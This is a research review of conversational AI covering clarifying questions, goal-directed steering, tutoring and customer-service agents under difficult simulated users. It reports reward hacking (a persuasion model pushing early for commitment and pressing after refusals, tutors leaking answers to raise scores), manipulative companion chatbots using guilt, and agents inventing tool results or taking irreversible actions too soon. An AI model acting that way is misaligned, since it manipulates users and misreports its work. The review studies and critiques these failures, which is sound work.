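In one example, a user asks for a company's operating loss carryforward, and the table has figures for both 2018 and 2019. Suppose the frozen model gives the correct figure, 73,260, a probability of 0.30 without a reply. These invented probabilities show what different questions would earn:

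| Question | Probability with the reply | *IG* | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Which period are you asking about?" | 0.90 | ln 3 = 1.10 | 0.33 |
| "Could you provide more context?" | 0.30 | ln 1 = 0 | 0 |
| A question that draws a misleading reply | 0.15 | ln 0.5 = −0.69, limited to −0.5 | −0.15 |

This reward can't help a model that never asks, because there is no question to score. The second reward therefore depends on whether annotators labelled the request ambiguous. The model gains 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous request and loses 0.3 for answering it without asking. It also loses 0.3 for asking about a clear request and gets 0 for answering one directly.

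The final answer earns up to 1 point for matching the correct one. In the example, asking about the period and then answering correctly would earn 1 + 0.33 + 0.3 = 1.63, while a wrong guess would score −0.3. During training, the model makes five attempts at each request, and the method makes attempts that score above average more likely. It credits the information-gain reward to the question and the other rewards to the whole attempt, adjusting the scale of each separately.

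The copy has to stay frozen, or the reward would shift as the model changed. When the model in training calculated the probabilities instead, it asked clarifying questions about only 23% of ambiguous requests.

The main test was PACIFIC, the set of questions about financial reports, with GPT-4o playing the user. This is how often different versions asked:

| Version | Ambiguous requests | Clear requests |
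|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, told to ask first | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, allowed to ask | 32.9% | 41.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned on examples | 0% | 0% |
| CIGAsk, no reward for timing | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| CIGAsk, no information gain | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| CIGAsk, both rewards | 87.3% | 26.0% |
| CIGAsk on Gemma 2 9B, both rewards | 81.3% | 3.1% |

The F1 score of the final answers rose from 0.581 after fine-tuning on examples to 0.795 with the full method. The timing reward did the most to make the model ask questions, while the information gain made its questions more useful. The information gain may also have encouraged some needless questions, since a reply can raise the probability of the right answer even when the request was clear.

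Only about 16% of the PACIFIC requests are ambiguous, so asking questions on 26% of the clear ones produces many needless questions. Roughly six in ten of the Qwen version's questions were needless, compared with about one in six of the Gemma version's. These rates correspond to F1 scores of about 54 for Qwen and 82 for Gemma on deciding when to ask. The older fine-tuned system in Deng and colleagues' evaluation scored 86.9 on nearly the same data, so CIGAsk's advance is combining that decision with useful questions and correct answers.

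CIGAsk was tested only with simulated users, and its results depend on the simulator being competent. When the small model Qwen2.5-3B replaced GPT-4o as the simulated user, the F1 score for final answers fell to 0.677. Qwen2.5-3B's reply matched the user's intended meaning in only one of the eight cases checked.

### Using disagreement to find unclear requests

CIGAsk needs people to label which requests are ambiguous. Yang, Zhao and Dou (2026), in *CLAIM*, try to avoid this by having five different models answer each request. They group answers with the same meaning and calculate the entropy,

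*E* = −Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*,

where *pᵢ* is the share of answers in group *i*. If all five agree, *E* is 0. If they split three to two, it is −0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.4 ln 0.4 = 0.67. The method treats a request as unclear when *E* is at least 0.45. A four-to-one split gives 0.50, so a single dissenting model is enough.

Models can also disagree on a clear question because it is hard. CLAIM therefore uses another model to judge whether the request lacks something important, and a further model to decide when that judgment conflicts with the signal from the models' disagreement. For unclear requests, it generates several questions, simulates the user's replies and keeps the question that most reduces the entropy of the models' answers. If the answers split 2–2–1 before the reply and 4–1 after it, the entropy falls from 1.05 to 0.50.

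The researchers used about 10,000 of the resulting examples to train an 8-billion-parameter model, so that a chatbot wouldn't need to query five others for each request. On the CLAMBER benchmark, the trained model correctly decided whether to ask a clarifying question 65.2% of the time. Qwen3-8B without this training scored 53.1%, and ClariLM, an earlier method that used about 120,000 examples, scored 64.2%. The paper doesn't give separate error rates for clear requests.

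Yang and colleagues also had three experts and a group of ordinary users compare CLAIM's responses with those of other models. CLAIM won more comparisons than it lost against most of them, though its advantage was smaller against larger models. The raters judged single responses, so they never saw whether a question led to a better answer.

### Is it habit or ability?

Models seem to answer instead of asking mostly out of habit, though they also seem only partly able to judge when to ask. The clearest evidence comes from prompting, which changes a model's behaviour without further training. When Shaikh and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to ask clarifying and follow-up questions where appropriate, the share of its messages with follow-up questions in emotional support conversations rose from 10.8% to 42.3%, compared with 27.9% for human supporters. Qwen2.5-7B likewise began asking about every financial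 request once the prompt required it.

The prompts didn't get the models to ask at the right times. GPT-3.5's clarifying questions matched the human supporters' timing slightly less often than chance would predict. When Qwen could choose whether to ask, it asked about clear requests more often than about ambiguous ones. This fits the earlier finding that models recognise ambiguity poorly and fail to ask even about the ambiguity they can recognise.

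The 2025 follow-up separated the two skills with RIFTS, a benchmark of 1,740 opening requests from real ChatGPT conversations. Some need a clarifying question, some a follow-up question and some a plain answer. Seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 23%, below the 33% expected from random choice. They nearly always answered when a plain answer was right, but when a question was needed, they asked the right kind only 2% of the time.

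Shaikh and colleagues then trained a separate model to predict, from the request alone, how the user would continue. They used its predictions to tell Llama 3.1 8B whether to ask a question and what kind. Llama's score rose to 54%. The benchmark favours this method because it contains requests on which similar predictors had been confident and correct. On ordinary conversations, the predictor was only modestly better than chance. Still, Llama could produce the right kind of question much more often when another model made the decision.

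A large change after training is weaker evidence that models answer out of habit, since training can also add a skill or teach the quirks of one dataset. CIGAsk learned from about 15,000 labelled financial examples, in which the unclear requests follow a few patterns. On NQ Open, a set of real Google searches that it hadn't trained on, it asked for clarification on only 9.4% of the questions. The researchers present this as healthy restraint, but Zhang and colleagues report that annotators judged about 56% of the questions in AmbigQA, which was built from the same collection, to be ambiguous. Even if those annotators were too quick to call questions ambiguous, CIGAsk probably missed many that it should have asked about.

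## Can models steer a conversation toward a goal?

Models can usually lead a simulated user to a goal someone else has chosen. They are less reliable at choosing the goal themselves, and many push toward it too fast. Most studies use a language model as the user, so there is little evidence from real people. The results for the newest models come mainly from tutoring.

### Choosing a goal and leading the user to it

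To steer a conversation, a system has to pick a suitable goal and plan steps toward it, then guide the user there over several turns. *ProactiveEval*, which appeared at a major language-processing conference in July 2026, tests this planning and guidance separately.

Each of its 328 test cases, or "environments", describes a user and a reason for the assistant to start a conversation. In one, the user keeps making impulse purchases and finds budgeting tedious, and the assistant knows some useful techniques. The reference goal is to encourage effective, enjoyable budgeting methods. The steps are to acknowledge the problem, introduce flexible methods, show their benefits and offer a simple way to start.

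The environments cover six domains: making recommendations, persuading users to change something in their lives, clarifying vague instructions, following up on earlier conversations, helping people who are stuck at a computer, and assisting wearers of smart glasses. GPT-4o wrote the environments from a tree of topics that the researchers had checked. For each one, it drafted five possible goals and combined their strengths into one reference goal. Three other models then tried to guess the goal, and if most succeeded, GPT-4o made the environment harder by replacing summaries with scattered details and adding irrelevant information. The researchers kept an environment only if most of five leading models judged its reference goal the best.

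In the planning test, the model writes its own goal and steps, and GPT-4o scores them from 1 to 10 against the reference. In the guidance test, the model receives a goal and steps and has up to six turns to lead a user played by GPT-4o toward the goal. The researchers set this user's agreeableness to low, medium or high, and a less agreeable user resists more. Each model holds 984 conversations across the three levels.

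GPT-4o also scores these from 1 to 10, deducting two to four points for each criterion the model fails. The criteria are leading the user to the goal step by step, tailoring the guidance to the user, taking an active tone, keeping messages short, and writing the way people write in online chats.

The 22 models all date from 2025 or earlier. These are the average scores for some of them, with and without step-by-step reasoning before each reply. DeepSeek's two scores come from separate models, V3 and the reasoning model R1.

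| Model | Planning, no reasoning | Planning, reasoning | Guidance, no reasoning | Guidance, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.39 | 7.40 | 9.01 | 8.95 |
| DeepSeek V3 / R1 | 6.54 | 7.60 | 8.78 | 8.60 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.86 | – | 8.61 | – |
| Qwen3-32B | 6.67 | 6.98 | 8.61 | 8.55 |
| Qwen3-235B | 6.43 | 6.81 | 8.55 | 8.36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.25 | 6.52 | 8.34 | 8.43 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.05 | 6.51 | 8.50 | 8.38 |
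| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.93 | – | 8.06 | – |

DeepSeek-R1 was best at planning and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was best at guiding. Every model scored lower on planning, but this doesn't prove that planning is harder, because the two tests use different rubrics. Models can also lose points for choosing a sensible goal that differs from GPT-4o's reference. Planning scores were lowest in the persuasion domain, where there are probably many reasonable goals.

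The guidance scores are close together, with Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, less than a point behind Claude. Much of Qwen's apparent skill at leading a conversation came from the plan it received. When the researchers removed the goal in a sample of environments, Qwen's guidance score fell from 8.15 to 6.05, while Claude's fell only from 8.92 to 7.98.

### Reasoning models plan better but push harder

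Six of the models can run with reasoning switched on or off. All six planned better with it on, though Claude's gain was negligible, but five scored 0.06 to 0.19 points lower on guidance. These drops are small given how much scores varied between runs. When the researchers repeated the guidance evaluation three times for V3 and R1, the standard deviations were 0.15 and 0.21.

They measured *target density*, the number of planned steps each message contained. Suppose the assistant opens the budgeting conversation with "Impulse buys are hard to resist, but a flexible budget lets you keep some treats and still save, so try listing this week's spending tonight." That message contains all four steps before the user has said anything. With reasoning, the Qwen and DeepSeek models put more steps into each message, especially the first. Claude and Gemini introduced the steps gradually with or without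 reasoning, so reasoning doesn't necessarily make a model rush through them.

Some reasoning models also put labels such as "sub-target 1" in their messages, or wrote several turns at once without waiting for the user. But reasoning made models less likely to open a persuasion attempt with a passive phrase such as "sounds like...". Some reasoning models did better with the least agreeable users, apparently because their longer messages gave more personal advice and examples.

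The judge, GPT-4o, is instructed to deduct points if the assistant delivers everything in a single message or limits the conversation to one turn. This scoring is based on the assumption that gradual guidance is better, which makes sense for changing someone's spending habits. It makes less sense in another of the environments, where a user has paused a strategy game to look for tips online and might prefer to get them all at once.

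### Leading an interview

An interviewer has to lead for much longer than six turns. *GuideLLM* (Duan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) is a system that interviews people and writes their autobiographies. It runs on GPT-4o and follows 23 topics, such as childhood memories, losses and regrets, from an established life-story interview. As the person talks, it records events in a graph and uses the connections between them to generate further questions. It also summarises earlier sessions and adjusts its tone to the emotion it detects in each reply.

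The researchers first tested it on simulated people. GPT-4-turbo played Barack Obama, the Australian writer Catherine Helen Spence and the fictional Jane Eyre, looking up its answers in their books. Ordinary chatbots prompted to act as interviewers often stopped leading the conversation and fell back on greetings, summaries and praise for the user's "commitment to sharing experiences". The researchers checked ten sessions per chatbot by hand and found that more than half of the ordinary chatbots' turns were empty repetition.

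GuideLLM's interviews touched on 86% of the important dates in Obama's book, compared with 57% for plain GPT-4o. For Spence's book, the figures were 37% and 5%. The Obama scores are all multiples of one seventh, so the gap for his book is probably two dates.

The results with people were much less clear. Forty-five participants talked to both GuideLLM and plain GPT-4o about a happy childhood memory, for eight minutes each, in random order and without knowing which was which. They then chose the better one or called it a tie:

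| Quality | Preferred GuideLLM | Preferred GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 40% | 33% |
| Identifying good questions to ask | 53% | 42% |
| Comfort | 31% | 40% |

With 45 participants, these differences amount to three to five people and could easily be chance. Duan and colleagues point out that eight minutes on one topic gave GuideLLM little opportunity to use its memory or its list of topics. Still, the result for comfort is a reason for caution about the simulated tests, in which a GPT-4 judge found GuideLLM more comforting than GPT-4o in 95% of comparisons for Obama and 80% for Spence. One possible explanation is that people felt less at ease with GuideLLM's questions, which some frequent AI users described as "more personal".

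### Why success rates reward pushing

A success rate measures only whether a conversation reached its goal, so it can't detect abrupt steering like ChatGPT's in the 2023 evaluation. The other common measure, the average number of turns, makes the problem worse because a system that makes its request in the first message finishes in fewer turns whenever the user agrees.

In *Stop Training Against Soft Users*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show how misleading these two measures can be. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to persuade people to donate to charity. A second model played the user and learned to resist when the system gave it no good reason to agree. A component called the warm-up helps the system introduce the cause and find out what the user thinks before asking for a commitment.

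The researchers also introduced a stricter measure of success. After each exchange, a judge model scores the user's reply 1 if it was rational, given the user's beliefs and wishes at that point, and −1 if it was irrational. If the user eventually agrees, the success counts only when the average score up to then is at least 0.7. For example, if a user agrees on the fourth turn after one irrational reply, the average is (1 + 1 + 1 − 1) / 4 = 0.5, so the success doesn't count. A single irrational reply rules out any success within the first six turns.

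They ran 99 test conversations with an easier simulated user and 99 with a more resistant one:

| User | System | Success | Average turns | Success with a rational user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | Full | 85.9% | 4.08 | 55.6% |
| Easier | No warm-up | 82.8% | 3.83 | 28.3% |
| Resistant | Full | 78.8% | 4.56 | 56.6% |
| Resistant | No warm-up | 72.7% | 4.55 | 28.3% |

Removing the warm-up did little damage by the usual measures, and it made the system quicker with the easier user. But the share of conversations that ended in a rational agreement fell by half. The researchers think the model had learned a shortcut of asking for a commitment early and relying on users who gave in without a reason. People agreed with the judge on 92% of the 425 user replies they checked, so its labels seem reasonably sound.

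The stricter measure scores the user's behaviour, so it detects pushing by the system only indirectly. If the system invented a moving story about a child and the user donated because of it, the user's reply could still count as rational.

The rationality test also can't make up for a goal that is too easy to reach. In emotional support conversations from the ESConv dataset, a conversation counted as a success if the user felt only "somewhat better". The same method succeeded with 99% of the easier users, in about two exchanges, and 95% of conversations passed the rationality test. Someone may rationally report feeling somewhat better after two kind messages, even though their problem hasn't changed. On EmpatheticDialogues, another emotional conversation dataset, the researchers required the problem to be resolved, and the success rate was 9%. Liu and colleagues warn against reading much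 into the ESConv result.

Measures of how the conversation unfolds detect haste more directly. Target density identifies messages that rush through several steps. *Enhancing Target-Guided Proactive Dialogue Systems via Conversational Scenario Modeling and Intent-Keyword Bridging* (2026) has raters score proactivity (introducing new topics) separately from coherence (whether the whole conversation flows naturally). A system that jumps abruptly from dogs to pianos would score well on proactivity but badly on coherence. Raters can only notice the jump if they see the earlier conversation. The paper also has them judge single utterances without context, and they can't tell from a good sentence about pianos that the user was talking about dogs.

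### Tutors that give away the answer

A tutor pushes too fast by telling the student the solution. Researchers call this *leakage*, and it covers more than the final answer. *EduFair-Bench* (2026) counts it as leakage if a tutor asks for 2 × 12 and then mentions "20 + 4".

Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to tutor a simulated student, the small model Llama-3.1-8B, in maths. After each conversation, the student tried the same problem again several times. The tutor's reward was

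*r* = share of attempts solved − λ, if a judge rejected the teaching,

and simply the share solved otherwise. The judges rejected conversations in which the tutor leaked the answer or was otherwise unhelpful as a teacher. Suppose telling the student the answer leads to 90% correct attempts and giving hints leads to 60%. With no penalty (λ = 0), telling earns 0.9 and hinting 0.6. With λ = 0.75, telling earns only 0.15, so hinting is better.

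The results on 500 new problems followed the same logic:

| Tutor | Rise in student's solve rate (points) | Conversations with a leaked solution |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| Trained, λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| Trained, λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| Trained, λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |
| GPT-4o | 33.1 | 35.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39.3 | 46.6% |
| LearnLM 2.0 Flash | 4.3 | 0.9% |

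The tutor that gave away nine in ten answers was among the best when judged only by the student's success. LearnLM, a model specialised for tutoring, hardly ever gave away a solution and looked nearly useless by this measure. The student could still see the conversation during the test, so it could copy whatever the tutor had said.

Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, changed the test. The student now attempts a new problem that needs the same method, and it sees only its own side of the conversation, with the tutor's words hidden. The learning gain is the improvement as a share of the room for improvement,

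gain = (after − before) / (1 − before),

when the student improves. A student who goes from 40% to 70% has a gain of 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5.

A tutor trained on this reward alone still gave away the solution in 61% of conversations. Doing so no longer raised students' test scores, but it didn't lower them either, so the reward did not discourage it. Macina and colleagues therefore gave the tutor a fixed penalty whenever it gave away the solution or said something false.

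Training with this full reward more than doubled how often their tutor asked students to justify their reasoning, although the reward did not include this. It also eliminated the tutor's useful habit of gradually withdrawing support and setting work for the student to do alone. That habit helps only on later problems, and each training conversation covered a single problem. A tutor that is patient within each conversation can therefore still rush the student over a whole course.

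The study also tested a newer model, Qwen3.8-27B. A scoring model rated its next message higher than the human teacher's in 82% of comparisons before the study's training and 89% after. The trained version matched Gemini 3.1 Pro on one tutoring benchmark and Claude Opus 4.8 on another. The larger model already had much of the skill before training, since a 4-billion-parameter model started with a win rate of 30% and reached 78% with training.

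All the students in training were simulated. Llama retains nothing after the conversation, so "learning" here means it wrote down reasoning it could reuse minutes later. Neither paper tested whether these tutors teach children better than a model that tells them the answer.

### Whose goal is it?

The tutor's refusal to give the answer is easy to defend. The student wants the answer now but presumably also wants to pass the exam, and the tutor can openly explain why it is holding back. Safety is another reason to steer. *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026), a report from the Center for Democracy and Technology, describes a man whose chatbot reportedly convinced him over several weeks that he had discovered a world-changing mathematical formula. A model that only follows the user's lead can do serious harm, and someone in that state needs it to change the direction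 of the conversation.

Other goals belong to the operator. The report lists 37 "dark patterns", deceptive or manipulative design choices that may undermine people's autonomy or wellbeing. Several are forms of steering. ChatGPT has ended replies with teasers such as "If you want, I'll tell you what it is", which keep the user talking. Users also can't easily tell whether a chatbot's product recommendation reflects their tastes or a commercial deal. The researchers drew their list from earlier work on websites, games and apps, then looked for examples in chatbots. Their examples show that many of these patterns exist, but not how common they are. They found no evidence of companies using chatbots to target people at vulnerable moments.

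A 2025 study by De Freitas and colleagues found that when users tried to say goodbye to companion chatbots such as Replika, the chatbots used guilt or the fear of missing out to try to keep them in 37% of cases. These tactics increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. A benchmark that counted continued conversation as success would rank the manipulative chatbots highest.

It's often hard to tell from a conversation whether steering is harmful. When Joshi and colleagues asked ChatGPT and Claude about furniture for a particular style of room, both asked for the room's dimensions and the user's current furniture and budget. They cite this as an example of "Privacy Zuckering", or prompting people to reveal more than they intended, but acknowledge that such questions can be helpful. By the standards of most research on clarification, these would be good questions. Whether they are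 harmful depends on whether the answers improve the advice and on what the company does with them.

Harmful patterns can arise even if no designer intends them. The report includes manipulative behaviour that emerges from training, and training that rewards engagement could produce guilt trips without anyone asking for them.

The issue is more serious in target-guided dialogue, which hides the goal from the user by design. Some tests reward the system for deceiving the user. In one *ProactiveEval* environment, the assistant has supposedly just attended a virtual reality concert, and one planned step is to describe the event to the user, although a language model has never been to a concert. Joshi and colleagues call this kind of pretence "playacting" and recommend that chatbots simulate emotions or roles only for users who choose it.

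A reasonable first test is whether the steering would still be acceptable if the user knew about it. A tutor passes, and so does an interviewer with a list of topics. A recommendation fails if it works only because the user mistakes it for small talk. But disclosure isn't enough, because manipulation can work on people who know what they are talking to. The users whom Replika made feel guilty presumably knew it was a chatbot. The report therefore also recommends that developers build in natural breaks, make it easy to leave and label paid recommendations.

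The success rate in the charity experiment doesn't show whether a system respects a refusal. If a user firmly refuses, the conversation counts as a failure whether the system accepts this or keeps pressing. Of the full system's 21 failures with resistant users, 20 contained at least three refusals, and repeated pressure was among the most common problems.

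## How do models cope with difficult users in service tasks?

Tool-using agents complete fewer tasks when users are difficult, but the drop varies widely with the agent and the kind of difficulty. In the most detailed tests, small talk hurt performance more than anger did. Agents mostly failed because they lost track of the task, invented information or acted too soon, and rarely because they ignored the user's feelings.

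### A difficult user who still supplies every fact

Shim and colleagues use GPT-4.1-mini to play the user, with extra components that alter its messages to produce their four kinds of difficult behaviour.

To create requests for unavailable services, a model reads the list of functions the agent can call and invents three extra requests that no function can meet, such as a special meal on the cheapest flight. The agent should decline these and finish the original booking. To create digressions, the simulator adds remarks or questions based on a randomly chosen persona. If the agent ignores them, the simulated user complains, sometimes instead of continuing with the task.

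An impatient simulated user is more likely to have an outburst when the agent reports a failure, or when it has not finished even though the user has supplied everything it needs. After the first outburst, the user stays sarcastic. To produce incomplete messages, the simulator either rewrites the user's words in the clipped style of real chat logs or cuts them off at a random point.

The component that tracks what the user has conveyed also handles cut-off messages, so if a message breaks off before the number of passengers, the user gives that number later. Another model then checks each finished conversation for missing information, and the researchers rerun any that fail. Only 37 of 1,230 conversations failed, and about half of those were false alarms, for example because the user had said "Wi-Fi" where the goal listed "internet".

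With this control, a lower score reflects how the user behaved rather than any information they left out. It also makes the test easier in one respect, because an agent that never asks a question still receives every fact in the end.

### Booking trips and changing orders

Shim and colleagues used two sets of tasks. In MultiWOZ, users plan a visit to Cambridge, England. The researchers chose 89 scenarios that each require several kinds of booking. One user wants a moderately priced international restaurant in the centre, with a table for two at 18:45 on Sunday, and a train from London Liverpool Street that arrives by 9:15 the same day. The agent has 11 functions, three of which only look up how the others work.

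τ-bench covers an online shop and an airline, and its agents must also follow company rules. The airline's database alone holds 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations, according to *CAST* (2026). In the standard version, as *Lost in Simulation* (2026) explains, an agent succeeds if the final database is exactly right and it has told the user everything the task requires. Shim and colleagues checked only the database. They used 157 of the 165 tasks, leaving out eight in which the right move is to transfer the customer to a person, and they removed the transfer function.

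*J-tau* (2026) reports that even after revision, τ-bench contains tasks that are impossible or have no single correct outcome. These faults make the absolute scores hard to interpret, but they matter less when comparing how the same agent performs on the same tasks with different users.

Five agents attempted every scenario four times, with a limit of 30 steps per conversation. All five models date from 2025 or earlier. These are their success rates:

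| Agent | Tasks | Cooperative | Unavailable services | Digression | Impatience | Incomplete messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | MultiWOZ | 92.7% | 89.3% | 89.3% | 90.7% | 88.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | τ-bench | 45.5% | 41.7% | 39.5% | 45.1% | 45.4% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | MultiWOZ | 23.6% | 16.9% | 9.8% | 26.7% | 14.7% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | τ-bench | 12.0% | 10.0% | 6.8% | 8.8% | 8.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | MultiWOZ | 77.8% | 62.4% | 57.3% | 69.4% | 69.9% |
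| Qwen3-235B | τ-bench | 41.4% | 36.8% | 32.3% | 37.6% | 39.3% |
| Qwen3-30B | MultiWOZ | 48.3% | 47.2% | 27.2% | 41.0% | 26.1% |
| Qwen3-30B | τ-bench | 27.9% | 26.6% | 20.4% | 24.8% | 30.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | MultiWOZ | 62.6% | 54.8% | 49.4% | 47.5% | 48.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | τ-bench | 21.8% | 18.5% | 14.7% | 17.8% | 16.4% |

Digression hurt most, lowering agents' scores by an average of 29.1% relative to their scores with cooperative users. The average relative drops were about 18% for incomplete messages, 12% for unavailable services and 11% for impatience. Weak agents have a large effect on these averages because they start from low scores. With digressing users, GPT-4.1-nano's fall from 23.6% to 9.8% counts as a 58% drop, while the average loss across agents is about 11 percentage points. On τ-bench, every agent did worst with digressing users, but on MultiWOZ only two of the five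 did.

Digressing users seem to have little effect on GPT-4.1-mini on MultiWOZ, where its success rate fell from 92.7% to 89.3%, a drop small enough to be due to chance. When users also sent incomplete messages, its success rate fell to 76.1%. That is a drop of 16.6 points, compared with 3.4 for digressions alone and 4.5 for incomplete messages alone. Four of the other five pairs of behaviours also did more harm on MultiWOZ than the sum of their separate effects. However, Shim and colleagues think this pair, the most damaging, is fairly rare in practice, because people who type in fragments seldom also make small talk.

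The success rate also depends on how the researchers produce the two behaviours. When they only described them in the simulator's prompt, with no extra components, GPT-4.1-mini still succeeded 87.6% of the time. Human annotators found the full simulator's users more realistic in about 70% of comparisons, which is some reason to trust the harder version.

### How each behaviour derails the agent

Requests for **unavailable services** led several agents to look up the same documentation repeatedly. GPT-4.1-mini made 0.57 repeated look-ups per MultiWOZ conversation, compared with 0.02 with cooperative users. These look-ups use up steps, and the share of conversations in which GPT-4.1-nano failed by reaching the step limit rose from 15% to 26%.

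Qwen3-235B seldom repeated itself, but it invented results for function calls it never made 1.13 times per conversation, compared with 0.33. In one sample conversation, a user asks for a private dining room and then asks to order a dish in advance. The agent has no function for either, but it promises to check and asks the user to hold on. It could have saved the user time by saying immediately that it could only book the table.

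**Digression** made agents neglect the booking. On MultiWOZ, Qwen3-235B failed to make any booking of a required kind 189 times, up from 59. GPT-4.1-nano drew the most complaints for ignoring what users said, and it ran out of steps in 44% of conversations. The simulator's rules contribute to this, since a real customer might let an unanswered remark about a holiday pass. But the step limit doesn't fully explain the failures, because Qwen3-30B still scored only 34.6% with digressing users when given 50 steps instead of 30, against 47.8% with cooperative ones.

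**Impatience** made all the agents apologise more. Qwen3-30B apologised in 25% of its messages on MultiWOZ, up from 3%. Shim and colleagues suspect that this comes from training on human preferences. They also suspect a loop in which an apology takes up a step without advancing the booking, the delay angers the user again, and the agent apologises again.

The loop is plausible, but the evidence for it is mixed. GPT-4.1-nano more than doubled its rate of apologies on MultiWOZ, yet it did slightly better with impatient users than with cooperative ones. If apologies hurt performance mainly by using up steps, a higher step limit should also have helped Qwen3-30B, but it scored 41.0% with impatient users at both limits.

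**Incomplete messages** led agents to guess how functions worked and call them with parameters that don't exist. Qwen3-30B made this error 6.44 times per MultiWOZ conversation, up from 4.78 with cooperative users. The error almost never occurred on τ-bench, where the agent's prompt contains the full documentation. Qwen3-30B also did no worse there with incomplete messages than with complete ones. The two benchmarks differ in other ways, but giving the agent its documentation from the start seems an easy precaution.

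### Testing a whole chatbot with challenging personas

A commercial chatbot usually combines a model with databases and other software, and any of these can fail. *ChatChecker* (Mayr, Schimpf and Bohné, 2025) presents a tool that tests such a system from the outside. GPT-4o invents users, plays them, and looks for *breakdowns*, points where the conversation becomes hard to continue smoothly. Some of the users are ordinary, and others have personalities designed to test the system's limits.

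They tested a travel assistant built on GPT-4 Turbo and a goal-setting coach built on GPT-4o, with 50 conversations for each kind of user. These are the averages per ten conversations:

| System | Users | Conversations with a breakdown | Breakdowns | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel assistant | Ordinary | 6.8 | 22.6 | 1.6 |
| Travel assistant | Challenging | 9.2 | 25.2 | 4.0 |
| Goal-setting coach | Ordinary | 3.8 | 4.2 | 0 |
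| Goal-setting coach | Challenging | 6.6 | 30.8 | 0 |

With challenging users, breakdowns rose from about 3% of the coach's replies to 13%. The effect on the travel assistant was less clear. Its conversations with challenging users were longer, but the share of replies with a breakdown was about the same (23%, compared with 25%). Crashes did increase. They happened when GPT-4 Turbo produced output in a format the surrounding software couldn't read, so a test of only how the model converses would have missed them.

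The breakdown counts are rough, since the detector misjudged about a third of the replies in a human-labelled English dataset. Mayr and colleagues looked through the conversations themselves and confirmed that the challenging users had exposed real problems. They did not investigate which user traits caused those problems, so the tool is better at finding faults in a particular product than at explaining why some users are hard to serve.

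### Newer models act before the user has finished

Two benchmarks from late 2026 show that newer models than those Shim and colleagues tested still have the problem. In *Context2Agent Bench*, Devanathan, E and colleagues (2026) had AI models build customer support agents from a company's internal documents. The finished agents and the simulated customers all ran on 5.6 Sol, a 2026 model. Each customer behaved in one of 14 ways and revealed certain facts only if asked, so an agent could fail by not asking for them, unlike in Shim and colleagues' test.

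Agents resolved 66% of the tickets from plain, cooperative customers and a smaller share from each of the other 13 customer types. The hardest customers were those who got a detail wrong and corrected it in their next message, whose tickets agents resolved less than half as often as the plain ones. Often the agent had already issued a payout, disabled an access key or closed the chat when the correction arrived, and it failed to undo the damage.

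This is under-clarification with immediate consequences. When a customer asks for a refund on a booking, the agent can ask "You'd like me to refund the Friday flight to Leeds, is that right?" to give them a chance to notice any mistake. Devanathan and colleagues recommend that agents confirm before any action that changes the records, and that developers give agents a way to reverse changes.

The next hardest were customers who demanded a human and those whose alarm or calm didn't fit the seriousness of the problem. A panicky tone could lead the agent to give a ticket a higher priority than the company's rules allowed. (Agents also granted polite requests for money the customer wasn't owed, but there the customer and the company want different things.)

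Devanathan and colleagues attribute the whole drop to poor information gathering, but their study design doesn't support so strong a claim. Each ticket was paired with only one type of customer, so some types may have received harder tickets. The gap for self-correcting customers is probably too large for ticket difficulty alone to explain, and the conversations show how those failures happened.

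*τ-Emotion-Bench* (Singh, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 580 service tasks with simulated users who had emotions such as frustration, anxiety or excitement and varied in politeness, urgency and trust. A user who became dissatisfied enough could leave, which counted as a failure. With Qwen3-235B playing the user, the best agent, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, succeeded in 55.9% of attempts. It tried each task three times and succeeded all three times on only 32.2% of tasks.

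These scores depend heavily on which model plays the user. GLM-5.3 succeeded 51.9% of the time when Qwen3-235B played the user and 78.6% when GLM-5.2 did. The main results include no calm users for comparison, so they show that agents are unreliable with emotional customers but not how much of that is due to the emotion.

A judge model classified the faults in 6,961 failed conversations from eight models. Missing or unnecessary actions made up 25% to 36% of the faults, depending on the type of service, while neglecting the user's emotions made up less than 1.7%. Expressing empathy didn't reliably help, and agents that expressed it also asked more follow-up questions. This fits the earlier experiments, in which agents apologized in response to the user's mood but neglected the booking.

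### Training on difficult users

Companies often train a small model on examples of their own service because it is cheaper to run than a large one. Shim and colleagues tried this with Qwen2.5-3B and 1,308 successful MultiWOZ conversations in which GPT-4.1-mini had been the agent. One version learned only from cooperative users. The other two learned from the same number of conversations, but only 40% of them were with cooperative users. The success rates were:

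| Training users | Cooperative | Unavailable services | Digression | Impatience | Incomplete messages | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative only | 91.6% | 61.2% | 83.1% | 85.1% | 73.0% | 78.8% |
| Mixed, 15% of each difficult type | 93.5% | 85.7% | 87.4% | 89.6% | 78.4% | 86.9% |
| Mixed, 30% incomplete and 10% of each other type | 91.6% | 85.7% | 85.7% | 87.6% | 82.3% | 86.6% |

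The first version of the model would look ready for customers if its developers tested it only on cooperative ones. But it failed more than a third of the time when users asked for something unavailable, perhaps because its training data had no examples of an agent declining a request. Adding difficult users to the training data fixed most of these failures without lowering the score for cooperative users. Extra training on incomplete messages improved how the model handled them but made it slightly worse elsewhere, so a company has to decide which customers it most needs to serve well.

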